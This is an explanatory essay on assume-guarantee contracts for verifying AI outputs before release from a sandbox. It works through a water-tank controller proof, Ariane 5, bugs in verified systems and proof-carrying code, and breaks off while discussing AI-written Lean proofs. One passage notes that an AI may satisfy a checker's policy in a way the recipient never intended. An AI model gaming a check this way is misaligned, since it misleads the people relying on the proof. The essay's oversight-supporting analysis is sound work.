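# Assume-guarantee contracts for AI outputs that leave a sandbox

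## What a proof inside a sandbox says about the world outside

An assume-guarantee contract specifies an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee that holds whenever the surroundings meet that assumption. Computer scientists devised such contracts to reason about programs that interact, and engineers later adopted them for cars and aircraft, whose parts come from many suppliers. The same form suits the output of an AI system that works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment in which people examine the output before they release it. The examiners may be able to prove something about the output there, for instance that a program never lets a water tank overflow. But the recipient (the person, program or machine that takes in the output after release) will use it somewhere else. Whether the proved property still holds then depends on facts about the recipient, the machine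 and the world, which the contract lists alongside the property.

### Inside the sandbox and outside it

A proof about a program has to cover everything the program's surroundings might do to it. In a sandbox they can do little, because the examiners supply every input and no other program writes to the same memory. A command that would start a motor or send a payment reaches only a simulation, or nothing. The examiners can therefore list the possible cases and deal with each.

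Aircraft designers get a similar benefit from partitioning, which keeps programs that share a computer from affecting one another except through declared channels. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, attributes most failures of systems built from components to unintended or incorrect interactions. Some of these occur along pathways the designers did not know about, and others are unexpected behaviour along known pathways. Partitioning closes the unknown pathways. A sandbox also controls the known ones, because the examiners decide what comes in along them.

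Release removes both kinds of control. The program that ran against a simulated tank now runs against a real one, and the demand for water comes from households instead of a test file. Rushby notes that the US aviation regulator certifies only airplanes and engines, never their components, because it has to consider how components interact within a specific system. An output released from a sandbox is a component in this sense, because the examiners studied it carefully but as part of a system it has now left.

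The facts that matter outside the sandbox depend on the kind of output. The recipient runs code, often many times and on a machine that the examiners have never seen, so the relevant facts are largely about that machine and the data it receives. An action is a single step that affects the world, such as opening a valve, and a plan is a set of actions that the AI system chooses in advance. Here the world has to keep behaving like the formal description against which the examiners verified the plan. Text, such as an answer or a recommendation, has little effect until somebody reads it and acts, so the assumption also has to cover what the reader understands and does.

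### Origins of assume-guarantee reasoning

The assumption in an assume-guarantee contract descends from the precondition. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes, provided that it does finish. The paper also considers moving a proved program to another machine. Computers hold only a limited range of whole numbers, and designs differ in how they handle results above that range. On a toy machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum 3 + 1 might have no result, or might give 3 or 0. Hoare argues that a proof that relies on one of these treatments must state it among the preconditions for using the program. The program can then be moved with complete confidence to any other machine that treats the sum in the same way. If it has to move to a machine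 that doesn't, the proof can be used to find the places that need changing.

A precondition covers only the moment a program starts. That is enough for a program that runs in isolation, where a variable keeps the value the program last gave it. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, observes that even this isolation is an assumption, which the operating system must maintain. For programs that can change each other's variables in shared storage, Jones added two conditions to the specification. A rely-condition states what interference from other programs the developer may assume, and a guarantee-condition limits the interference the finished program may cause. Earlier methods proved completed components separately, then checked whether the proofs interfered with one another. Jones objected that this final check could expose a mistaken assumption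 after a great deal of work had been built on it.

In a 1985 paper, Amir Pnueli applied the idea to temporal logic, a logic for statements about how things change over time. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, credit him with the first assumption/guarantee specifications in that form. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) explain why systems that keep interacting with their environment need more than preconditions. Suppose the environment passes values to a system through a register, and reading and writing each take several steps. If the system reads while the environment is still writing, it may get a completely arbitrary value. Preventing this requires a protocol that the environment follows throughout, which a condition on the starting state cannot express.

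In software engineering, Bertrand Meyer popularised preconditions and postconditions under the name "design by contract". Engineers of physical systems took up the idea partly because carmakers and aircraft builders assemble subsystems from different suppliers. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) cites an industry survey in which 63 percent of automotive integration and verification tasks ran late. It attributes part of the trouble to designers who work on one layer of a system and rely on hidden assumptions about the other layers, which nobody can check against the facts. The monograph unites the various traditions in a general theory that defines a contract as a set of correct implementations and a set of legal environments.

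### A program for a water tank

In a hypothetical example of the definitions, an AI system in a sandbox has written a program to control a small town's water tank. The tank has straight walls and a floor area of 100 square metres. The town considers any level between 1 and 5 metres safe. A pump adds 60 cubic metres an hour when it runs, and the townspeople draw between 10 and 40 cubic metres an hour. At the start of each hour, the program checks the level and, if it is below 3 metres, runs the pump for the whole hour. Otherwise it leaves the pump off.

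(The AI system might have delivered its work in another form: single pump commands for somebody to approve, a schedule for the coming day, or written advice to the operator. The tank would be the same, but the assumptions would differ.)

The examiners want to show that the tank's level stays safe indefinitely. They prove the stronger claim that a level starting between 2.6 and 3.5 metres never leaves that range.

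1. Over 100 square metres, 60 cubic metres of water make a layer 0.6 metres deep. The running pump therefore raises the level by 0.6 metres an hour, while demand lowers it by between 0.1 and 0.4 metres an hour.
2. Suppose that the hour starts with the level at 2.6 metres or more but below 3. The pump runs, and the level rises by at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 metres and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 metres. It ends the hour no lower than 2.8 metres and below 3.5.
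3. Suppose instead that the hour starts with the level between 3 and 3.5 metres. The pump stays off, and the level falls by 0.1 to 0.4 metres. It ends the hour between 2.6 and 3.4 metres.
4. In each case the level moves in only one direction during the hour, so at every moment it lies between its starting and its final value. It cannot leave the range and come back before the next reading.
5. Every hour that starts within the range therefore ends within it, and the next hour starts where the last one ended. By induction the level stays between 2.6 and 3.5 metres for as long as the program runs.

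Step 4 assumes that the rate of demand stays between 10 and 40 cubic metres an hour at every moment, which is slightly stronger than limiting the hourly totals. If the town drew 30 cubic metres in the first ten minutes of an hour and nothing for the rest, the total would be within the limits, but the level could dip below its starting value while the pump was running.

### The proof written as a contract

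Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. Both are sets of behaviours. A behaviour is a complete history of everything that the contract mentions, which for the tank means the water level, the demand and the pump command at every moment. The assumption A contains all histories in which

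- the level at the start is between 2.6 and 3.5 metres;
- the rate of demand is always between 10 and 40 cubic metres an hour;
- the pump adds 60 cubic metres an hour whenever the program commands it to run, and nothing otherwise;
- the tank measures 100 square metres at every height, and water enters only through the pump and leaves only through demand.

The guarantee G contains all histories in which the level stays between 2.6 and 3.5 metres.

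Let M be the set of histories that are possible with the program in charge. The program settles only the pump commands, so M includes histories with any demand whatever. The program satisfies the contract if every behaviour in M that is also in A is in G as well, or in symbols

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

The five steps above prove exactly this. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a software tool for computing with contracts, defines an environment of a contract as anything whose behaviours all lie in A, and an implementation as a component that meets G in any such environment. The word "any" matters to whoever judges a contract, because a simulation with typical summer demand covers only a handful of the histories in A, while the proof covers all of them, including one in which the town switches between 10 and 40 at the worst possible moments.

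#### When the assumption is false

Now suppose a large fire breaks out and the fire brigade's hoses raise total demand to 90 cubic metres an hour. The level stands at 3 metres, so the program leaves the pump off, and after an hour the level is 2.1 metres. From then on the pump runs constantly, but the level still falls by 0.3 metres an hour. Five hours after the fire began, the level is 0.9 metres, which is below the safe limit. The program has still satisfied its contract, because the formula applies only to histories in A and this history is not in A.

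The saturated form of a contract replaces the guarantee G with G ∪ ¬A, that is, G together with every behaviour outside the assumption A. A program satisfies the original contract if and only if all its behaviours lie in this larger set. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) proves in the proof assistant Coq that saturation never changes what satisfies a contract. For the tank, the saturated guarantee is that either the level stays between 2.6 and 3.5 metres or one of the four conditions fails at some point. A recipient who sees only the words "proved to stay between 2.6 and 3.5 metres" isn't told that the result depends on those conditions.

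In the extreme case, A contains no behaviour. This can happen by accident, for example if somebody adds a clause that the outlet valve is shut to a list that already has the town drawing at least 10 cubic metres an hour. No history meets both clauses, so M ∩ A is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every G. Every program then satisfies the contract, including one that never starts the pump. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. In the theory of Benveniste and colleagues, the contract with an empty assumption is at the top of the ordering, which makes it the weakest contract. A simple precaution is to exhibit one history that meets every clause. For the tank, a constant demand of 25 cubic metres an hour and a starting level of 3 metres will do.

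Read literally, the formula has a further problem. Since a behaviour is a complete history, a fire in the tenth year puts the whole history outside A, and the formula then guarantees nothing about even the first hour of the first year. Abadi and Lamport deal with this in their 1994 paper by requiring that if the environment has met the assumption up to some step, the system must meet its guarantee up to the step after it. They point out that the looser formula admits no additional programs in practice, because a program could exploit the difference only by predicting that its environment would break the assumption. The hour-by-hour proof for the tank supports a version that is nearly as strong, in which the guarantee lasts at least until one of the conditions first fails, because the level at any moment depends only on what has happened so far. A contract for an output that will stay in use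 for years should make this timing explicit.

#### Discharging an assumption

Before the contract can support a statement about the actual tank, someone has to discharge the assumption, which means establishing that it holds in this particular use. Depending on the clause, that may take a proof, a check, monitoring or a binding commitment. The operator can check the starting level before switching the program on, but can't check future demand in advance. A flow meter on the outlet can detect when demand leaves its limits, and the fire brigade can commit to drawing from the river. If another program controls a valve that caps the outflow, a proof about that program might permanently discharge the upper limit on demand.

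Putting a condition into A does not make it true. Abadi and Lamport insist in *Composing Specifications* that the environment part of a specification is an assumption and never a constraint. In their keyboard example, a specification may assume that the user presses one key at a time, and the system then guarantees proper behaviour only for users who do so. Nobody can implement a specification that requires the user to press one key at a time, because the system cannot control what the user presses. Likewise, whoever writes the tank program can make assumptions about the town's taps but cannot control them.

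#### Comparing contracts

A recipient can use refinement to check whether one contract can replace another. When both contracts are in saturated form, a contract (A, G) refines a contract (A′, G′) if its assumption is weaker or the same (A ⊇ A′) and its guarantee is stronger or the same (G ⊆ G′). Any component that satisfies (A, G) then also satisfies (A′, G′) and works in every environment that (A′, G′) allows. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) still uses these definitions unchanged.

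The saturated form prevents false comparisons between contracts. Suppose two contracts share the tank's assumption, but one guarantees "the level is safe" and the other guarantees "the level is safe or demand has exceeded 40". Exactly the same programs satisfy both, because demand never exceeds 40 under this assumption, even though the second guarantee looks weaker. After saturation, the two guarantees are the same set.

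If the town had asked only for a level between 1 and 5 metres under the four conditions listed above, the proved contract would refine that request, because it has the same assumption and guarantees a narrower range. The examiners could also have proved a second contract for the same program, which assumes that demand varies between 0 and 60 cubic metres an hour and that the tank starts between 2.4 and 3.6 metres. Under those assumptions, the level rises by 0 to 0.6 metres in an hour with the pump on and falls by 0 to 0.6 metres with it off, so it stays between 2.4 and 3.6 metres. This contract also refines the town's request, and it allows for up to 50% more demand. Neither contract refines the other, since the first has the tighter guarantee and the second has the weaker assumption.

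The examiners don't have to choose between the two contracts, because Benveniste and colleagues define a conjunction of contracts for such cases. They illustrate it with a control unit that has one contract for normal operation and another for operation with a fault. For the tank, the conjunction requires the level to stay between 2.4 and 3.6 metres under the wider conditions, and between 2.6 and 3.5 whenever the narrower ones hold. A recipient who cannot be sure of the limit of 40 would benefit from asking for the conjunction. The limit of 60 cannot be raised, because if demand stays above what the pump can deliver, the tank eventually runs dry whatever rule the program follows.

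In all these versions, the clauses of A cover the quantities in the arithmetic, but the proof also assumes that the number the program compares with 3 is the true water level and that the program runs at the start of every hour. No clause includes either assumption, so a faulty level sensor could cause the tank to empty even if every condition in A held.

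## Listing the assumptions behind a proof

A proof checker would not detect that the water tank's contract lacks a clause about the level gauge, because it rejects a proof only when a step doesn't follow from the stated assumptions, and here every step does. Whoever writes a contract therefore has to look beyond the proof for unstated facts that the proof depends on.

### What a program does and what people want

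Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, explain why a program's correctness is never enough by itself. A requirement R describes what the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification S describes what the machine does at its interface, using only events that the machine can detect or cause. To get from one to the other, the developer needs facts E about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The task is to find a specification such that

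S, E ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from S and E together.

Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The controlling computer can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect that a visitor has gone in. Three facts about the turnstile fill the gap:

- pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so there are never more entries than pushes;
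- nobody can push the barrier while it is locked;
- hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push.

The computer therefore only has to keep the number of pushes from exceeding the number of coins, and it has 760 milliseconds after the last paid push to lock the barrier. If the zoo installed a turnstile without damping, the program would still meet its specification, but a second visitor might get in before the lock closed.

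Jackson and Zave also show how to handle an unknown fact. They cannot tell how the mechanism reacts to two lock signals in a row, which might break it or have no effect. So they state the fact about locking only for cases where lock and unlock signals alternate, and add to the specification that the machine must alternate them. The program then has one more requirement to meet, but the contract does not rely on a guess about the hardware.

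They insist on separating facts from goals. "The level stays below 5 metres" could be a fact about a tank with an overflow pipe or a goal for the pump program, and an author who confuses the two may assume what the program was supposed to achieve. They also give each basic formal term a designation, an informal description that lets someone recognise the thing in the world, and define other terms using the basic ones.

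For the tank, R is the condition that the water level stays between 1 and 5 metres. S is the rule the program applies to the gauge reading each hour to control the pump. E contains the four clauses of the contract. Writing a designation for "level" shows that E needs another clause to connect the gauge reading to the water level, because R is about the water and S can only be about the reading.

### Six kinds of assumption

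The search for such clauses should cover six kinds of assumption.

1. The theorem's own preconditions are the hypotheses in its formal statement, including the type and range of every variable. Hoare's condition on how a machine treats large sums belongs here.
2. The trusted base is everything the proof relies on without proving it, such as the proof checker, compiler, runtime and hardware. It also includes any statement that the author told the checker to accept without proof.
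3. Effects missing from the model are things that the output can cause or suffer but for which the formal description has no term. The tank model has no term for the well that feeds the pump, although long pumping may lower it.
4. Fidelity is the condition that the formal state remains a true description of the world while the system runs. The gauge belongs here.
5. Adequacy is the condition that meeting the formal property is enough for the protection people actually want. A tank can stay between 1 and 5 metres and hold contaminated water.
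6. Each of these assumptions also has a duration. It may have to hold at the start, at every reading, or for as long as anyone uses the output.

(Fidelity and adequacy have formal definitions, which come with the discussion of actions.)

*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, distinguishes preconditions that a guarantee needs in order to be true from those added only to make the proof easier. For example, proving that a text-padding function lines up its output is much easier for plain English characters than for all of Unicode, even if the function handles both. When an assumption made for convenience fails, the proof no longer applies, but the program may still work. The article also notes that a wrong property and a false assumption can be hard to tell apart. Early proofs of binary search overlooked the limits of machine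 integers, which can be called either one. For a contract, the label doesn't matter as long as the assumption is listed.

Assumptions can be found by reading the proof or by starting from a failure and looking for its possible causes. Rushby observes that an assumption is a hazard with "not" in front of it. Suppose the town's tank has run dry although all four clauses held. The gauge may have stuck at a high reading, the computer may have crashed with the pump off, or its clock may have stopped. The negation of each possible cause is a clause missing from the list.

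### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement. Engineers had reused the system's design, particularly its software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

One function in that software aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed an interrupted countdown to restart quickly. The function had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that the software would stay common to both rockets. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity, called the "horizontal bias", and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

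The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They had found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and 36.7 seconds after ignition the value became too large to convert. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then processed diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

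A second assumption turned the error into a disaster. The designers expected exceptions to come from random hardware faults, which a backup can cover, so the specification required the processor to shut down after any exception. But both units ran the same software, so the same number caused both to shut down.

The project team missed several chances to notice the problem. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the equipment tests did not use it. The full system simulations replaced the real unit with a software stand-in. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found nothing in the source code explaining why the three variables were left unprotected. It argued that every mission-critical device should carry a "declaration of limitation", which would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory.

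#### The dispute about contracts

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the accident a "reuse specification error". They think the analysis was right for Ariane 4, and that engineers who have proved that something cannot happen are entitled not to check for it. They blame the error on stating the limit only in an obscure part of a document and not in the code. They propose a precondition on the conversion routine, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, and think it would probably have prevented the crash, because any competent quality team would have checked each call against it.

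Ken Garlington, a developer of flight-control software, doubted every step of this argument in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He pointed out that the team considered an excessive value improbable and might never have written the condition. Even the condition that Jézéquel and Meyer wrote with hindsight is wrong. Their routine takes an integer as input, but the failure occurred during the conversion to an integer, before their check would have run. The condition also has no lower limit, so a large negative value would pass the check and cause the same failure. Even a correct condition might have gone unchecked, because the supplier of the unit did not have the Ariane 5 flight profile, and the contractor that did have it had taken part in the decision to leave it out. Garlington considered a realistic test of the integrated system a more reliable remedy.

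In the online debate that followed, Robert Dewar, an advocate of the programming language Ada, said that almost any extra care in this area would have prevented the crash. Jézéquel replied to Garlington that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context, but that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary.

Garlington's criticisms of the proposed precondition are correct, but they don't apply to this weaker claim, and nobody in the dispute defended reuse without such a check. The check requires knowing both the limit built into the component and the values the component will encounter in its new setting. On Ariane 5, the limit was hard to find and the new values were missing from the specification. An entry in a list of assumptions should therefore give the limit, the reason it held in the old setting, and who has the data for the new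 one.

### Faults in verified systems

The Ariane software had no formal proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that each had one. IronFleet and Verdi keep several servers in agreement about a sequence of operations, and Chapar stores data on several servers and preserves the order of cause and effect. The researchers read the code, tested it while disrupting the network and disks, and found 16 bugs.

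| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one call to the operating system returns a client's whole request, and crashed when it returned part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice |
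| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Of the 11 bugs in the shim layer, five concerned communication, three files and three resource limits. In one of the resource-limit bugs, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not model stack memory. In a separate bug, Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost both.

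The researchers spent more than eight months on the work and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. In four widely used unverified systems, a year of bug reports contained 12 protocol errors. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. The locations are still informative. The proofs seem to have protected what they covered, and the failures clustered in the few hundred lines where verified code met everything else. With only three systems and 16 bugs, the proportions may not carry over to other software. (A more recent case, the verified compression library lean-zip, belongs to the discussion of released code.)

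The study also suggests a way to test whether a guarantee is too weak. IronFleet's specification did not forbid duplicate execution, although the program contained code to prevent it. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the proof still went through. They then built a tool that disables pieces of a program at random and reruns the verifier. If the program still verifies without something the recipient depends on, the guarantee doesn't cover it. IronFleet's developers disputed that the omission was a bug, since they understood the standard property they had proved as not including protection against duplicates. A recipient who understood the property differently would still have relied on protection that the proof didn't guarantee.

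An examiner can similarly test whether a clause of the assumption is needed by deleting it and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the clause can be dropped, and the recipient has one fewer condition to discharge.

### Computing the weakest assumption

For small models, a computer can find the assumption by itself. In 2002 Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, presented an algorithm for components with finitely many states. It looks for the weakest assumption, the one that admits every environment in which the component has the desired property and excludes all others. In outline, the algorithm

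1. combines the component with the property and marks every state in which the property fails as an error;
2. works backwards and also marks every state from which the component can reach an error by internal steps, since the environment cannot prevent those;
3. groups the states that the environment cannot tell apart, because the same visible events lead to them, and forbids any event that could take a member of the group to an error.

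The remaining sequences of events form the weakest assumption. Giannakopoulou, Pasareanu and Barringer (2005) describe two other possible results, which are that the component has the property in every environment or that it has the property in none.

In a cruder version of the tank, the level is always a whole number of metres. It starts at 3, and levels from 1 to 5 are safe. If the level is below 3 at the start of an hour, the program runs the pump, which adds 2 metres. The town draws 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres each hour. An hour that starts at level 1 or 3 ends at 3 minus the draw, so a draw of 3 empties the tank. An hour that starts at 2 or 4 ends at 4 minus the draw, which is always safe. The town can therefore draw 3 metres only when the level is even. Because the tank starts at an odd level and the pump adds 2 metres at a time, the level is even exactly when the town has drawn an odd total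 so far. The weakest assumption that keeps the tank safe is that the town draws 3 metres in an hour only if its total before that hour is odd.

The computed assumption is correct, but no town could promise it, and its rule about odd totals comes only from measuring in whole metres. Somebody has to replace it with a stronger assumption that a real party can guarantee, such as a limit of 2 metres an hour. The computed assumption is still useful for showing how much permissible behaviour the simpler one excludes.

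The method is hard to apply to larger systems because it depends on model checking, an exhaustive search that has to store the states it has explored. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu say that storing them is impossible for most realistic systems, so they divide a system into components and have a program learn the assumptions between them.

Finite models can also hide a case. Rushby demonstrates this with a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors perform the same calculation f and a checker compares their results. A tool searches for a way the pair could deliver a wrong answer without raising an alarm. The engineer adds an assumption that rules it out, and the search starts again. The process ended with four assumptions, one of which rules out the case where two healthy processors receive different wrong inputs, y and z, and f gives the same result for both. An engineer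 who made the model finite by replacing f with a simple function such as x + 1 would never see this case, because x + 1 always differs for different inputs. Once the case is known, it is easy to remove by having each processor also send its input to the checker, which detects that the inputs differ.

No such method can produce a condition about something the model leaves out. If one variable stands for both the water level and the gauge reading, the computed assumption can never include a condition about the gauge.

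### The water tank's list

Going through the six kinds of assumption for the tank produces a longer list than the original four clauses. The contract's author can check each assumption, monitor it, assign it to someone who commits to keeping it true, accept the risk that it is false, or weaken it and prove the guarantee again.

| Assumption | Kind | When it must hold | Possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
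| The level starts between 2.6 and 3.5 metres | Precondition | At the start | Check with a measuring rod |
| Demand stays between 10 and 40 cubic metres an hour | Precondition | Throughout | Monitor with a flow meter; assign the fire brigade's share to the brigade |
| The pump adds 60 cubic metres an hour on command, and nothing otherwise | Precondition | Throughout | Monitor the flow; assign maintenance |
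| The tank has the stated shape and no leaks | Precondition | Throughout | Check now and at each inspection |
| The installed program follows the rule in the proof | Trusted base | After every change of software | Check the compiled program |
| The program runs at the start of every hour | Trusted base | Every hour | Weaken and prove again |
| The well can supply the pump | Missing effect | Throughout | Check its capacity; assign the watch on it to the waterworks |
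| The gauge shows the true level | Fidelity | At every reading | Weaken and prove again; monitor |
| A level between 1 and 5 metres gives the town the water it needs | Adequacy | While the town relies on the tank | Assign to the water engineer, or accept |

#### Allowing for errors in the gauge

No gauge is exact, so the assumption that the reading equals the level is false. We can instead assume that the reading is within 0.1 metres of the level.

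1. If the program runs the pump, the reading was below 3, so the true level was below 3.1. It rises by at most 0.5 metres and ends the hour below 3.6.
2. If the program leaves the pump off, the reading was at least 3, so the true level was at least 2.9. It falls by at most 0.4 metres and ends the hour no lower than 2.5.
3. With the pump on the level only rises, and with the pump off it only falls. A level that starts between 2.5 and 3.6 metres therefore stays there.

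The new contract assumes less about the gauge, and its guarantee about the water level is slightly weaker. The proved range widens from 2.6–3.5 to 2.5–3.6 metres, which is still well inside the town's limits.

The same argument covers late readings, provided that the pump keeps obeying the last command it received. Let e be the largest gauge error in metres and T the longest time between readings in hours. The level then stays between 3 − e − 0.4T and 3 + e + 0.5T, if it starts there. To keep it between 1 and 5 metres, it is enough that

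e + 0.5T ≤ 2.

With hourly readings, the gauge may be wrong by as much as 1.5 metres. With a perfect gauge, the program may go four hours without a reading. The program cannot have both allowances at once, so a contract that stated each limit separately would guarantee too much. The condition also cannot be weakened, because if the sum exceeded 2, a low gauge reading could cause the pump to start when the water was just below 3 + e metres, and at minimum demand the water would rise past 5 metres.

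#### A gauge that sticks

No fixed limit on the error covers a gauge that sticks. If it sticks at 2.9 metres, the pump never switches off, and water that starts at 3 metres passes 5 after four hours of minimum demand. A monitor can help because the water level has to change. It rises by at least 0.4 metres in two hours with the pump on, and falls by at least 0.3 metres in three hours with it off. An error of 0.1 metres in either direction can hide a change of at most 0.2 metres, so a working gauge cannot give three identical readings in a row with the pump on, or four with it off.

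If a monitor raises an alarm in these cases, the true level is still between 1.3 and 4.6 metres, even if the gauge stuck just after the last good reading. At the fastest possible rates, the operator then has 45 minutes before the tank leaves its safe range. With the monitor, the proof relies on an assumption about a person instead of one about the gauge, so the waterworks must make sure that somebody on duty can reach the pump in that time.

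This monitor would not detect a gauge that drifts slowly while still moving, so the operator also needs to check the gauge's readings against a measuring rod occasionally. How often depends on how fast such gauges drift and how much of the 1.5 metres the contract has already used. Lightning could destroy the gauge, the monitor and the alarm together. The town might reasonably accept that risk, provided the contract lists it and the reason for accepting it, so that another town that wants to reuse the program can decide whether the reason applies there too.

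## Releasing code with a proof the recipient can check

A second town that wants to reuse the tank program receives a file of machine instructions. The list of assumptions is of little use unless the town knows that the proof is about this file. With proof-carrying code, the program comes with a proof that the recipient checks before running it, so the second town doesn't have to take the word of the first town or the company that runs the AI system.

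### How proof-carrying code works

Operating systems sometimes let applications install their own code in the kernel, where it runs faster but a fault can crash the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, devised proof-carrying code for this situation. It works in five steps.

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. The policy consists of a precondition, which describes the state in which the recipient will start the program, a set of logical rules, and a generator, which turns a program into a statement to prove.
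2. The producer runs the generator on the finished machine code. The generator works through the instructions from last to first and computes one logical statement. If the statement is true, the program cannot break the policy when it starts in a state that meets the precondition.
3. The producer proves the statement using the published rules and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The recipient runs the generator on the code that arrived, and checks that the attached proof proves the resulting statement.
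5. If it does, the recipient can run the program any number of times without checking it again.

The precondition is the assumption of a contract. The recipient both writes it and discharges it, since the recipient controls how the program starts.

For the tank, suppose the waterworks' computer keeps the gauge reading, in whole centimetres, at memory location G. It runs the pump when location P holds 1 and stops it when P holds 0. Under the waterworks' policy, the program may read G and write to P but touch no other memory. When it finishes, P must hold 1 if G holds less than 300, and 0 otherwise. The program does the following:

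1. copy the number at G into x;
2. if x is at least 300, go to step 5;
3. write 1 to P;
4. stop;
5. write 0 to P;
6. stop.

Call the gauge reading g. Working backwards, the generator finds that step 5 is acceptable only if the program may write to P and g is at least 300. Step 3 is acceptable only if the program may write to P and g is below 300. Step 2 chooses between them by looking at x, and step 1 makes x equal to g, provided that the program may read G. The statement to prove is that the precondition implies all of the following:

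- the program may read G;
- if g ≥ 300, the program may write to P and g ≥ 300;
- if g < 300, the program may write to P and g < 300.

This is easy to prove from a precondition that allows the program to read G and write to P. The precondition must also require G and P to be different locations, because otherwise the pump command would overwrite the gauge reading. Necula and Lee needed a similar clause in their experiments.

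Suppose somebody changes the 300 in step 2 to 500. The last line becomes "if g < 500, the program may write to P and g < 300", which is false for a reading of 400. No valid proof of it exists, so the waterworks rejects the program. A tampered program passes only if the attached proof, which may also have been altered, proves the new statement, and in that case the program still obeys the policy. A digital signature would be weaker protection because it shows only where the code came from, and even trusted people make mistakes, as Necula (1997) points out in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

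The producer's honesty and competence don't matter, because the recipient computes the statement to be proved from the code it will actually run, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the producer found it. Necula concludes that the recipient has to trust only the checker and the soundness of its own policy. The 1996 checker was about five pages of C.

### The packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. The policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and to write only to the scratch memory. It also banned backward jumps, so every filter was guaranteed to finish. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured them on a 175-megahertz workstation.

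| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code, and the theorem prover usually found them in 5 to 10 seconds. The standard method at the time was to interpret each filter and check every memory access as it ran, which was about ten times slower. Compared with that method, the fourth filter made up for the time spent on its proof after 1,200 packets, just over a second of traffic on the researchers' network.

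These filters contain no loops. For a program with a loop, somebody has to supply an invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand even for a 39-instruction checksum routine, and they considered producing proofs the main obstacle to widespread use of the method.

### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems have largely removed that obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working mostly on its own. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean's kernel, a program of a few thousand lines, checks every step, so nobody needs to read the whole proof.

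A recipient of such a proof should concentrate on the policy and the trusted base. People who spent months writing a proof often noticed that the specification was wrong. An AI system can prove a badly chosen property as quickly as a good one. It may also find a program that satisfies the policy in a way the recipient never intended. Necula and Lee's model of the processor, for example, leaves out timing, so a program could pass their check and still reveal a secret through its running time.

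In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, suggests a way to make policies easier to get right. The recipient can write a slow program that is obviously correct and use it as the specification. The AI system then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result.

### The lean-zip test

De Moura's article also introduced lean-zip, which became the best-known test of a program that AI systems both wrote and proved. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had AI agents convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean with minimal guidance. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and the agents then proved theorems about it. In the main theorem, `data` is any sequence of bytes and `level` is any compression setting:

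`data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024 → decompress (compress data level) = ok data`

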